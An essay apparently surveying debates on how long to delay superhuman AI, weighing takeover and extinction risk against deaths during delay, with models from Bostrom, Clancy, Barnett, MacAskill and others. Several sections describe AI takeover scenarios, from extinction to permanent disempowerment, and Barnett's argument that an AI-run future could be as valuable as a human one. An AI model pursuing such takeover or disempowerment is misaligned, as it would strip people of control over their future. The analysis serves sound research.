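The table shows how some of these assumptions change the value gained by cutting launch risk and the value lost by delaying, counting only value that comes after launch.

| Assumption | Gain from cutting launch risk | Loss from delay | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every future life counts for a hundredth as much | 100 times smaller | 100 times smaller | unchanged |
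| Half as many people live at every future date | halved | halved | unchanged |
| Constant yearly risk or discount rate of 0.1% | far smaller | about the same for a short delay | 10 years |
| Another species replaces us after a million years | far smaller | about the same | 10,000 years |

A constant risk or discount rate changes the ratio between the gain from safety and the loss from a short delay, because the gain is spread over the whole future, while the delay removes only a few years near the beginning.

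### The case of a year without science

The ratio doesn't settle the decision if delay also harms people in the near future. For example, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024) asks whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for one year. A pause would postpone the time when small groups can engineer deadly viruses, but it would also make people poorer and less healthy.

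In his simplest version, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.26% through longer life. It also exposes the child to one more year of engineered viruses. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the extra danger puts two lives at stake. With d as the extra chance of dying in that year, the costs and benefits are equal when

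2 × d = 0.125% + 0.26%, so d ≈ 0.2%.

Clancy's fuller models put the break-even point at about 0.13% to 0.15%. He estimates the actual danger using a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, debated existential risks. The experts' answers imply an extra death rate of about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.002%. On those figures alone, pausing science would do more harm than good.

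Clancy sees little ethical reason to give future people less weight. He discounts because each year brings some chance that past trends will stop being a useful guide, perhaps because AI transforms the economy. In the basic model, he assumes that pausing science doesn't affect what happens after such a change, so he doesn't have to estimate the value of that later period.

Extinction breaks this assumption, because a civilisation that dies out never reaches the later period. Clancy therefore has to add the value of that period back into the calculation. The experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction from engineered pandemics in each dangerous year, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. With the experts' figure, one version of the model favours slower science if the later future is worth more than about 100 years of the world's current welfare. With the superforecasters'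 figure, the threshold is well over 10,000 years.

If welfare stayed at today's level forever, the future would be worth 100 years at a combined discount rate and extinction risk of 1% a year, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who trusts the experts could therefore favour the pause even with a fairly high discount rate, but someone who trusts the superforecasters would need a rate close to zero.

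Clancy's figures don't apply directly to superhuman AI, because he studies biological dangers and a halt to science in general. But an AI delay that held back medicine would have a similar mix of harms and benefits.

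## Whether a takeover by AI would destroy the value at stake

The calculations so far have assumed that a catastrophe caused by AI would destroy all the value of the future. An asteroid could do that by leaving Earth lifeless and the galaxies unsettled, but an AI able to overpower humanity could probably build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies without us. On the impersonal view, happy machines in that civilisation would count as much as happy people.

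Matthew Barnett bases his main objection to delay on this difference. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he compares three moral outlooks. A total utilitarian wants a universe full of happy beings and has no reason to care whether they are human. Someone who cares about people alive now wants AI to be safe but also wants its benefits soon. Barnett argues that only someone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake has a clear reason to accept a long delay. In his view, the standard case for delay therefore depends on a preference for our own species, even though it sounds utilitarian.

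Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls an AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". He argues that it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not an astronomical one, so he weighs the danger to those people against what AI could do for them. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. A simple count of present lives gives the same answers. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million lives in expectation, while about 62 million people die in a year. Cutting it by one percentage point would save 80 million, while about 620 million people die in ten years.

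Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, since planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. If he is right, there is a reason not to delay even if a takeover would destroy everything. But people could keep improving planes after crashes, and humanity might not get a second attempt after a failed launch of superhuman AI.

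His comparison with an asteroid applies only to AI that can keep running without humans. In a comment on the 2026 essay, Toby Tremlett points out that people could use a weaker AI to make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running.

### How good the AI's future would have to be

Let k be the value of a future run by AI after a takeover, divided by the value of a future run by humans. k is 0 if the AI does nothing worthwhile with the galaxies, and 1 if its civilisation is as good as ours. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − k) of the value of a human-run future. At Ord's loss rate of 1 part in 5 billion a year, that gain offsets the loss from a delay of 50 million × (1 − k) years.

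The rule for choosing a launch date changes in the same way. If all launch risk is the risk of a takeover, the expected value of launching after t years is proportional to

e^(−(δ + h)t) × (1 − (1 − k) × p(t))

The last column of the table applies this to the earlier worked example, where launch risk starts at 20% and background risk is 0.1% a year. It assumes that a background catastrophe destroys all the value at stake, and that any superhuman AI ends the background risk, whether or not it takes over.

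| Value of an AI-run future (k) | Delay worth one percentage point, counting only lost galaxies | Best wait with background risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 25 million years | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 5 million years | 7 years |
| 0.99 | 500,000 years | none |
| 1 | none | none |

If k is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the long-run future worse.

The middle column shows that Barnett's objection adds little to the case for launching sooner to save galaxies. The galaxies lost in a ten-year delay would outweigh one percentage point of takeover risk only if k were above 0.9999998. The objection matters more when there is background risk. A nuclear war that ended civilisation before the launch would prevent both the AI-run and the human-run future, so the better the AI-run future would be, the worse it is to risk such a war by waiting. In this example, launching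 at once is best if k is above about 0.95.

The objection most affects the scale claim. If k is 1, preventing a takeover does not increase the total value of the far future, so the enormous number of future lives no longer outweighs the interests of people alive now. Whether a delay is justified could then depend on how many people alive now would die during it.

However, k has to be extremely close to 1 for that to happen. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the lowest total that Greaves and MacAskill cite. At k = 0.99, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is still worth 10 billion lives, far more than the 620 million people who would die during a ten-year delay. Those deaths could outweigh the gain only if k were above about 0.9995. With 10⁴⁵ future lives, the two futures would have to be equal in value to within one part in 10³⁴. Denkenberger makes this objection in a comment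 on Barnett's essay, and thinks the two futures are extremely unlikely to be so nearly equal.

### Whether AI successors would be conscious

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect k to be very low. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they care about minds of every kind and deny that they are defending humans against machines. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but oppose building it before people know how to make it turn out well.

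One of their reasons is that superhuman AI may not be conscious in the way that matters morally. If it has no experiences, and doesn't create other beings that do, a total utilitarian who counts only experiences would find its civilisation worthless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI's civilisation is conscious and as good as ours, and a 10% chance that it has no experiences. The expected value of k is then 0.9, so reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is still worth 5 million years of lost galaxies.

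In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett gives reasons to think that such AIs are likely to be conscious. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer could do as well as a brain. Barnett adds that under preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of experiences, an AI might matter morally even if it were not conscious.

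These arguments make conscious AI plausible, but they don't show that k is near 1. The octopus is evidence that evolution can produce consciousness in very different nervous systems, though those systems are all made of living cells. Even if AIs are conscious, they may not be happy.

Doubts about machine consciousness also apply to the value of a human-run future, because the largest estimates of its population count digital people. But if no digital mind can be conscious, people who remained in control could find this out and fill the galaxies with biological life instead, while an AI that didn't care about consciousness would have no reason to do so.

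### What AI successors would want

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even a conscious AI would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Soares gives the example of an AI that burns the Earth for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The shows satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Christiano, quoted by Barnett, compares such an AI to a company rather than a child. He thinks it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space to maximise its version of profit as to imagine machine descendants making their version of art.

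Barnett replies that even an AI with an odd goal could take conscious satisfaction in achieving it. He sees no reason to value a person's enjoyment of owning a luxury watch more than an AI's pleasure in making a paperclip. Because developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing, he also expects it to absorb human ideas about what is valuable, even if its preferences don't match ours exactly.

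In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah uses a toy model to explain why he would still expect to lose from a takeover. The model has a million possible sets of values that all use humanity's basic moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that shares human values gives yours a weight of 1 in 1,000, while an AI whose values come from a new random draw gives yours an average weight of 1 in a million. If value is proportional to weight, k is 0.001 from your point of view, and one percentage point of takeover risk is worth almost the full 50 million years.

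Shah's model assumes that your values are one arbitrary set among many. Barnett thinks utilitarian values are less arbitrary, because creating lots of good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of intelligent being might adopt. He adds that few humans are utilitarians, so an AI wouldn't have to be very utilitarian to match us. Shah accepts that his model may exaggerate how arbitrary utilitarianism is, but thinks that empathy and the experience of pleasure and pain, which an AI might lack, help explain why some humans are utilitarians.

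Barnett also asks why Shah doesn't worry as much about future generations of humans, since their values will differ from ours too. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah answers that he shares far more background with future humans than with an AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his.

A takeover would also be evidence about the AI's values, because it would show that the AI was willing to kill or subjugate eight billion people, even if its developers had trained it on human moral ideas. Barnett cites the good behaviour of today's AI models as evidence that alignment is going well, but that behaviour is weak evidence about the values of an AI that would do this.

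He expects that if humans stayed in control, they would spend most of their resources on their own comfort and wealth. Any happiness among the AIs doing the work would then be a by-product, and he sees no reason why human consumption would produce more of it than an AI civilisation's consumption would.

Shah relays the reply that computers designed to support good experiences could produce far more value than computers doing ordinary work. If they produce 1,000 times as much for the same resources, and humans devote 1% of their resources to them, that 1% produces about ten times as much value as the rest. An AI civilisation that did only the ordinary work would then have a k of about 0.09. So human control could be very valuable even if only a small minority of people cared about filling the universe with good lives, as long as the others let them use a small share of it.

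### If nobody knows which future is better

Barnett answers that k is uncertain in both directions, since an AI-run future might be better or worse than a human-run one. For example, he suggests that humans might leave large areas wild, while an AI would use them for data centres that supported immense numbers of conscious minds. He finds it plausible that preventing a takeover is roughly neutral for a total utilitarian.

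The gain from reducing takeover risk depends on the expected value of k, so uncertainty about k makes a takeover neutral only if the chances of a bad AI-run future are balanced by chances of one better than ours. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its expected value is 0.5, and avoiding one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 25 million years of delay. The gain disappears if k is equally likely to be 0 or 2, because its expected value is then 1.

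Humans who stay in control can learn more about how good an AI-run future would be before they decide whether to hand over control. Suppose a human-run future is worth 1 and an AI-run future is worth k, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If people eventually discover which is true, they could keep control if k is 0 and hand it over if k is 2, for an expected value of 1.5. A takeover now removes that choice and has an expected value of only 1. The advantage of staying in control is smaller if people would refuse to hand it over even when they should.

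Yudkowsky and Soares expect most possible AIs to be intolerant of other ways of life. They argue that people who want a future with many kinds of civilisation can't give absolute power to a mind that would prevent the others from existing, which they describe as a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance. A takeover by such a mind would exclude everyone else, including the strange machine civilisations that a human-run future could make room for.

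An AI takeover could be worse than an asteroid that wiped out humanity, because after an asteroid another civilisation might still settle the galaxies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. He suggests that the possibility of such replacements could reduce the value of preventing human extinction by about 75%, assuming they would do as well as we would.

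On those figures, human extinction from an ordinary cause, such as an asteroid, loses only a quarter of the value of a human-run future, because others would eventually replace us. An AI that took all the galaxies and wasted them would shut out those replacements too, so the loss would be four times as large. For a takeover to do no more long-term harm than the asteroid, the AI-run future would have to be at least three-quarters as good as ours.

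Barnett is right that the argument about asteroids doesn't automatically apply to AI. As MacAskill also says, anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the far future has to believe that AI would make worse use of that future than humans would. But someone can believe this because of what the AI is likely to value, without giving humans any special importance.

### Whether preventing a takeover has a lasting effect

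Even if an AI-run future would be worse, preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Barnett considers it realistic that humans would keep control for a little longer, perhaps for centuries, and lose it anyway. He says supporters of delay need to show that delay permanently improves the future. He thinks people would be deeply sceptical of such a claim about housing policy or a war, and he bases his case for a pragmatic discount rate on the same scepticism.

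Let s be the chance that preventing a takeover now keeps humans in control permanently. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains about 0.01 × s × (1 − k). At k = 0.9, this gain equals the loss of galaxies from 5 million years of delay if s is 100%, and from about 50,000 years if s is 1%.

Denkenberger replies that the stakes remain astronomical even if the chance of eventually losing control is 99.9999999%. This is true of the scale claim, since with 10⁴⁵ future lives and k = 0.9, the gain is still 10³³ lives. But the ratio claim fails, because at that value of s, removing one percentage point of takeover risk justifies only about two days of delay. Nearly all the expected value comes from AI-run futures, which a delay also postpones.

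Such a small value of s would be hard to defend. Human control would include control by successors whom people had deliberately chosen, even if they weren't biological humans. MacAskill also describes several ways that whoever holds power when superhuman AI arrives could keep it for a very long time. A world government could write a constitution, build an AI whose goal was to enforce it, and put that AI in charge of robot soldiers and police. It could store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally restart the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Rulers could stop their own ageing. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could hold them indefinitely.

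MacAskill suggests that a government could secure its power in stages, using ten years of secure rule to secure another twenty, and then forty more. The same methods could preserve a cruel dictatorship as easily as a free society. They make preventing an AI takeover more likely to have a permanent effect, but they also make it more important which people are in charge.

MacAskill argues that we have a long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover only if we can predict whether one civilisation will be better than another. If we can, we should also ask which human-run futures are better, for example whether it would be better for the United States or China to become dominant. He thinks longtermists often miss this.

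### Humans who survive without power

An AI could take control without killing everyone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that this is a likely result of building superhuman AI soon. Keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take a tiny share of the resources available to such an AI, so it would need to care about us only slightly. Training on human writing might make it care that much.

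One commenter on the post calls this balance very fragile, because an AI that cared a little less would use our resources for something else, and one that cared a little more would share real power with us. Another argues that an AI could easily spare the sunlight Earth needs and still not leave it to us, just as a billionaire could easily spare a few dollars but won't give them to you.

For people alive today, surviving an AI takeover without power over the future could be much better than extinction, and perhaps better than their present lives. But their survival would make hardly any difference to the value of the far future. If humans kept one galaxy out of 20 billion and the AI wasted the rest, only 1 part in 20 billion of the future's value would remain. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls such an outcome an existential catastrophe even if the AI conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas.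 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also expects a takeover without extinction to make the future much less good. Estimates of the long-term harm from AI should therefore use the chance of a takeover, not the chance that AI kills everyone.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues that most discussions of timing consider far too short a period. Humanity could wait 1,000 years before building superhuman AI and still settle most of the galaxies it can now reach. By Ord's figures, that delay would put 1 in 5 million of them out of reach, while a takeover might leave us almost none.

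The usual objection is that engineered diseases or wars would probably destroy us during such a long wait. The post replies that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control those dangers too. This is somewhat plausible, since both tasks require governments to cooperate for a long time. But inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a small biology laboratory, so enforcing a pause on AI would be only weak evidence that governments could control engineered diseases.

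### How good a human-run future would be

The factor k compares an AI-run future with a human-run one, but the human-run future may fall far short of what is possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the view that everything depends on alignment. Even with AI that does what its users want, a small group could seize power, people could mistreat digital minds, or governments could divide up space badly.

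Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, also by MacAskill, compares these problems with the risk of extinction or takeover. It supposes that we have an 80% chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century and that, if we avoid one, the future will on average be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. The essay says these figures are close to MacAskill's own views.

- Removing all the risk of a worthless future gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the value of the best future.
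- Making every surviving future as good as the best one gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

If there is a 20% risk of losing all future value, and the average quality of the future is otherwise 10% of the best possible, then raising that quality to 100% would do 36 times as much good as removing the risk. Raising it to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

The 10% figure is a judgement that depends on how hard it is to create a very good future. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that, without a serious joint effort to reach such a future, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve more than half of what is possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people may still be likely to hit a narrow target. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. A very good future is likely only if enough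 powerful people aim for it and know what it would involve.

A low estimate for the human-run future also means k could be further above 1. If humans would achieve 10% of what is possible, an ideal AI civilisation would have a k of 10. A one in ten chance of that would give the AI-run future the same expected value as the human-run one, even if it were otherwise worthless. But if good futures are hard to reach even for people who are trying, an AI with unplanned values seems unlikely to reach one by accident.

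MacAskill notes that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated, and so to make poor use of its survival. If safety work prevents takeover mainly in such worlds, the human-run futures it saves will be worse than average, which is another reason to set k higher in those cases.

A future that is 10% as good as possible would have to improve only to 10.000000002% to make up for the galaxies lost in a year's delay. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would have to improve much more, but still modestly, from 10% to 10.01% for each year of delay, even if the delay did nothing to prevent a takeover.

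A delay could raise or lower the future's quality, depending on what people do with the time. They could agree on how to treat digital minds, for example, or prevent any one group from taking power. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against prioritizing such improvements is that they are hard to make.

In a forum comment, MacAskill supports slowing the rapid development of superhuman AI, particularly by pausing at human level. But he expects the benefits to grow no faster than the logarithm of the time taken, so each doubling of the period adds no more than the last. If each doubling improves the future by 1% and background risk is 0.1% a year, stretching the transition from one year to two improves the future by about 1% and adds 0.1% of risk. Lengthening it further stops being worthwhile at about 14 years.

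### If there is more suffering than happiness

All these calculations assume that the human-run future is worth having. It might not be, for example if people created vast numbers of digital workers and treated them cruelly. Whether it is also depends on how much weight suffering gets. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill personally estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. At 4 times the weight, the future is worth having only if suffering makes up less than 20% of all happiness and suffering combined. At 10 times, the limit is about 9%. MacAskill still thinks that working to make good futures better is probably more important than preventing terrible ones, partly because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad.

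If the expected value of the future were negative, preventing extinction and developing superhuman AI sooner would both make the total value worse. Preventing an AI takeover could still be good if the AI would cause even more suffering than humans would. Someone who refuses to regard human extinction as an improvement can reject the assumption that the total value of the outcome determines what we should do.

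Being unsure whether the future's value is positive or negative has a different effect. Suppose the human-run future has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1, for an expected value of 0.2. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then gains 0.002, a fifth of what it would gain if the future were certain to be worth 1. The loss from delay also falls to a fifth, so a one-point reduction in risk is still worth a delay of 50 million years. But moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 0.02, ten times as much as reducing extinction risk by the same amount.

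## Weighing future lives against people alive now

Each year 62 million people die, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superhuman AI would end most deaths, launching it a year later would harm people alive now about as much as raising the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. That percentage is nearly 40 million times the share of galaxies that Ord estimates is lost each year.

The figure of 0.75 is based on the assumption that people who die in the coming year would have gained as much from superhuman AI as everyone else. The figure is about right if AI would stop ageing, because an 80-year-old would then gain centuries of life, just as a child would. It is too high if AI would only cure today's diseases. Suppose those who die in a year would have gained ten years on average, while the average person would lose 40 to extinction. A year's delay would then be as bad as about 0.19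 percentage points of extinction risk.

### Living long enough to benefit

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom briefly considers what his argument means for people who count only existing lives. He starts with the case where nobody alive at the time will survive long enough to use much of the universe's resources. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He compares this loss to world poverty, hunger and disease. On these assumptions, preventing extinction is one very important cause among several, and people should choose among them based on what they are best placed to do.

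He then argues that some people alive now might live to see the stars settled, if researchers learned to halt and reverse ageing. Forecasts of technology have a poor record, so he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Those who survived could gain billions of years of subjective life. A 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected 10 million years, compared with the 40 years a person would otherwise lose to extinction.

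That sum is right only if more years and resources keep making a life better. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why their value should diminish sharply.

On these assumptions, someone who counts only existing people wants humanity to survive and wants the people alive now to live until the benefits arrive. These goals can conflict, and Bostrom concludes that such a person has to weigh people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

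Assuming a more valuable future after superhuman AI does little to settle that conflict. A person who dies of cancer the year before a successful launch loses the same future as a person killed by a failed launch, so if that future is a thousand times more valuable, both losses are a thousand times larger. Once the value is large, the decision depends mainly on how fast people are dying and how fast the launch is getting safer.

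### Forty years or 1,400

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom puts numbers on this choice. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superhuman AI. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Suppose the only options are to launch now, with a chance x of killing everyone, or never to launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

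(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%.

The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the size of the assumed benefit. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom's rule for how long to wait has the same form as the rule for background risk, but it uses an ordinary person's chance of dying instead of the chance of a global catastrophe. If people have 40 years left on average, their chance of dying is 2.5% a year. The table applies Bostrom's rule to different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

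| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| Highest risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 10% | 3% |

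Most of the waits are under ten years. As in the impersonal model, the longest come when safety progress is slow but still useful.

These waits are far shorter than the impersonal ones. In the earlier worked example, the best wait was 30 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year. Someone who counted only living people and used Bostrom's death rate would wait less than four months.

People alive now would also accept much more danger. Suppose the chance that launching superhuman AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting nine years raises it to 774, with the risk still at 32%. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, but so many people would die before the launch that life expectancy would fall to about 507.

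### How firm the short waits are

The constant 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's table is too high for short delays. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of their risk of dying lies decades ahead, and only about 0.75% of living people now die each year. With a starting AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the table gives eight months as the best wait for people alive now. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years, or about nine if the rate has risen to 1% by then as today's population ages.

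Caring less about later years also lengthens the wait. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 97% limit in the simple model falls to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. The wait in the 50% case grows from nine years to 15. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shrinks to about six years, since each year of delay postpones the better life. Bostrom finds that once life after launch is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the date, because people already want most of all to live to see it.

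Many people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical figure from health economics. For a choice between 40 years and 1,400, this lowers the highest acceptable risk of death only from 97% to 93%. A person who saw little point in living beyond 100 would accept far less risk.

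The best launch date differs from person to person. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A society that gave extra weight to its worst-off members would therefore launch sooner. People also care about their relatives, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

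Bostrom doubts that people would argue that the old have already had a full life if they themselves could be healthy in old age. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

Slowing ageing by other means would change the calculation more than most of these adjustments. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superhuman AI, Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch it, because most people alive now could expect to survive that long. Critics complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because the case for hurrying depends on there being no slower, safer way to save the same people.

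Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. He adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In some of his scenarios, even people who plan to pause at the end do better by speeding up the earlier work, because they reach the "safety windfall" sooner.

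### When AI brings money instead of years

Economists have asked how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Chad Jones considers a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same chance of extinction each year it runs.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a 10% rise in income more than avoiding a 1% risk of extinction. A planner should therefore stop when people value a year of life at more than ten times their yearly income. If they now value it at six times their income, the stopping point depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as incomes rise.

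- If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33%.
- If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

The faster the value of extra money falls as people get richer, the less reason rich people have to risk death for more of it. Longer life is different because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Someone with 40 years left who is offered 80 instead could accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50%, however rich they are. Bostrom summarises Jones's results as showing that the total risk worth taking is much higher if AI also reduces deaths. A person-affecting case for developing AI quickly therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic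 growth.

### Killing everyone with some probability, or some people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe in his simple model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader objected that this makes two very different choices equivalent. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. In the second, the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 people have now, so both pass the model's test, though most people would call the second choice monstrous.

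The reader added that the first choice is worse in one way, because it will probably leave nobody to have children and rebuild. Anyone who gives future people even a little weight should therefore prefer the second choice. The same comparison applies to Bostrom's less extreme results, including the launch at a 32% risk.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

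His reply weakens the charge that accepting a risky launch amounts to approving mass murder, but it doesn't answer the point about rebuilding. His model leaves out anything that matters beyond present lives. A gamble that ends humanity is as bad as one that kills the same expected number of people without ending it only if nothing else matters. The statistician Olle Häggström separately objects that people have not consented to the gamble.

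Other critics said that living people themselves care whether humanity goes on. They want their children to have children, and many would be horrified to learn that theirs was the last generation, even if they could live out their own lives comfortably. A model that counts only years of healthy life omits this. Giving such preferences a little weight can justify a much longer delay. With a 50% starting risk, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the launch risk would fall from 32% to 16%.

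Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his final opinion. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it can help to work out what each plausible view implies before trying to combine them. He had done the same for the impersonal view in 2003. He also thinks governments' actions look more like concern for their present citizens than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, and the 2026 paper states its limits in its subtitle and opening pages. But a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily mistake a result about one moral view for advice about what to do.

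### How much risk a year of delay is worth

People can express how they weigh the living against future generations as a single number, the smallest reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay. Several people proposed figures in the comments on Katja Grace's LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Grace had written that most people are on the same side about AI risk, since everyone benefits from a great future and from not being dead. Barnett replied that he and his opponents often disagree about values as well as facts, for example about how bad it would be if a delay let their ageing parents die.

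Logan Riggs suggested the simplest rule, that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least one percentage point, because about 1% of people die each year. Michael Dickens pointed out that this gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet, and Riggs agreed.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed 0.1 percentage points. His figure allows for wars, pandemics and other shocks during a delay, which might leave AI in worse hands. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would lower it to 0.002. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought 0.1 was far too high to describe what societies want. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a one in a thousand chance of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that 0.01 was closer. Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 than to 0.1.

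Each rate implies a view of how bad extinction is compared with ordinary deaths. If a year's delay leads to 62 million deaths, someone who would accept it to reduce extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is treating extinction as at least as bad as 620 billion deaths. The table leaves out Greenblatt's 0.1 because that figure includes harms other than deaths.

| Rule | Risk a year's delay must remove (percentage points) | Deaths that extinction is as bad as |
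|---|---|---|
| Riggs, counting only living people | 1 | 6.2 billion |
| Habryka, on what societies would accept | 0.01 | 620 billion |
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 | 3.1 trillion |
| Counting 10¹⁴ future lives in full | 0.00006 | 100 trillion |

Riggs's rule implies fewer deaths than there are people because it rounds the death rate up to 1%. Even Greenblatt's lower figure gives the future only about a thirtieth of the weight it would have if each of 10¹⁴ future lives counted as much as a present one. He and Habryka care a lot about the future, but their rates are far from what the largest population estimates would imply.

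Barnett and Greenblatt both looked for evidence in how people behave. Barnett argued that societies spend vast sums on health care and very little on preventing extinction, and that birth rates are falling. Greenblatt answered that people also spend little on stopping ageing and seem to care much more about children living full lives than about old people living longer. He suggested starting from the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and roughly halving it. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine targets the diseases of old age without being labelled that way, and Greenblatt partly agreed.

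Spending is a poor guide to how bad people think extinction would be, because they may neglect it if they think it unlikely or if no single person can do much about it. In later comments, Barnett cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked plainly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But in the same study, most people did find it uniquely bad when asked to suppose that survival would lead to a very long and very good future. Their answers seem to depend on what they imagine would be lost.

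The disagreement about values may matter less than the disagreement about how much a pause would reduce risk. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk from AI. If the risk is 20%, a five-year pause would remove ten percentage points, or two per year, which passes even Riggs's test. Barnett expects hardly any reduction. If each year of delay removed only 0.05 percentage points, the pause would fail Riggs's test but pass Habryka's. So the choice of exchange rate affects whether a pause is worthwhile only when delay improves safety a little.

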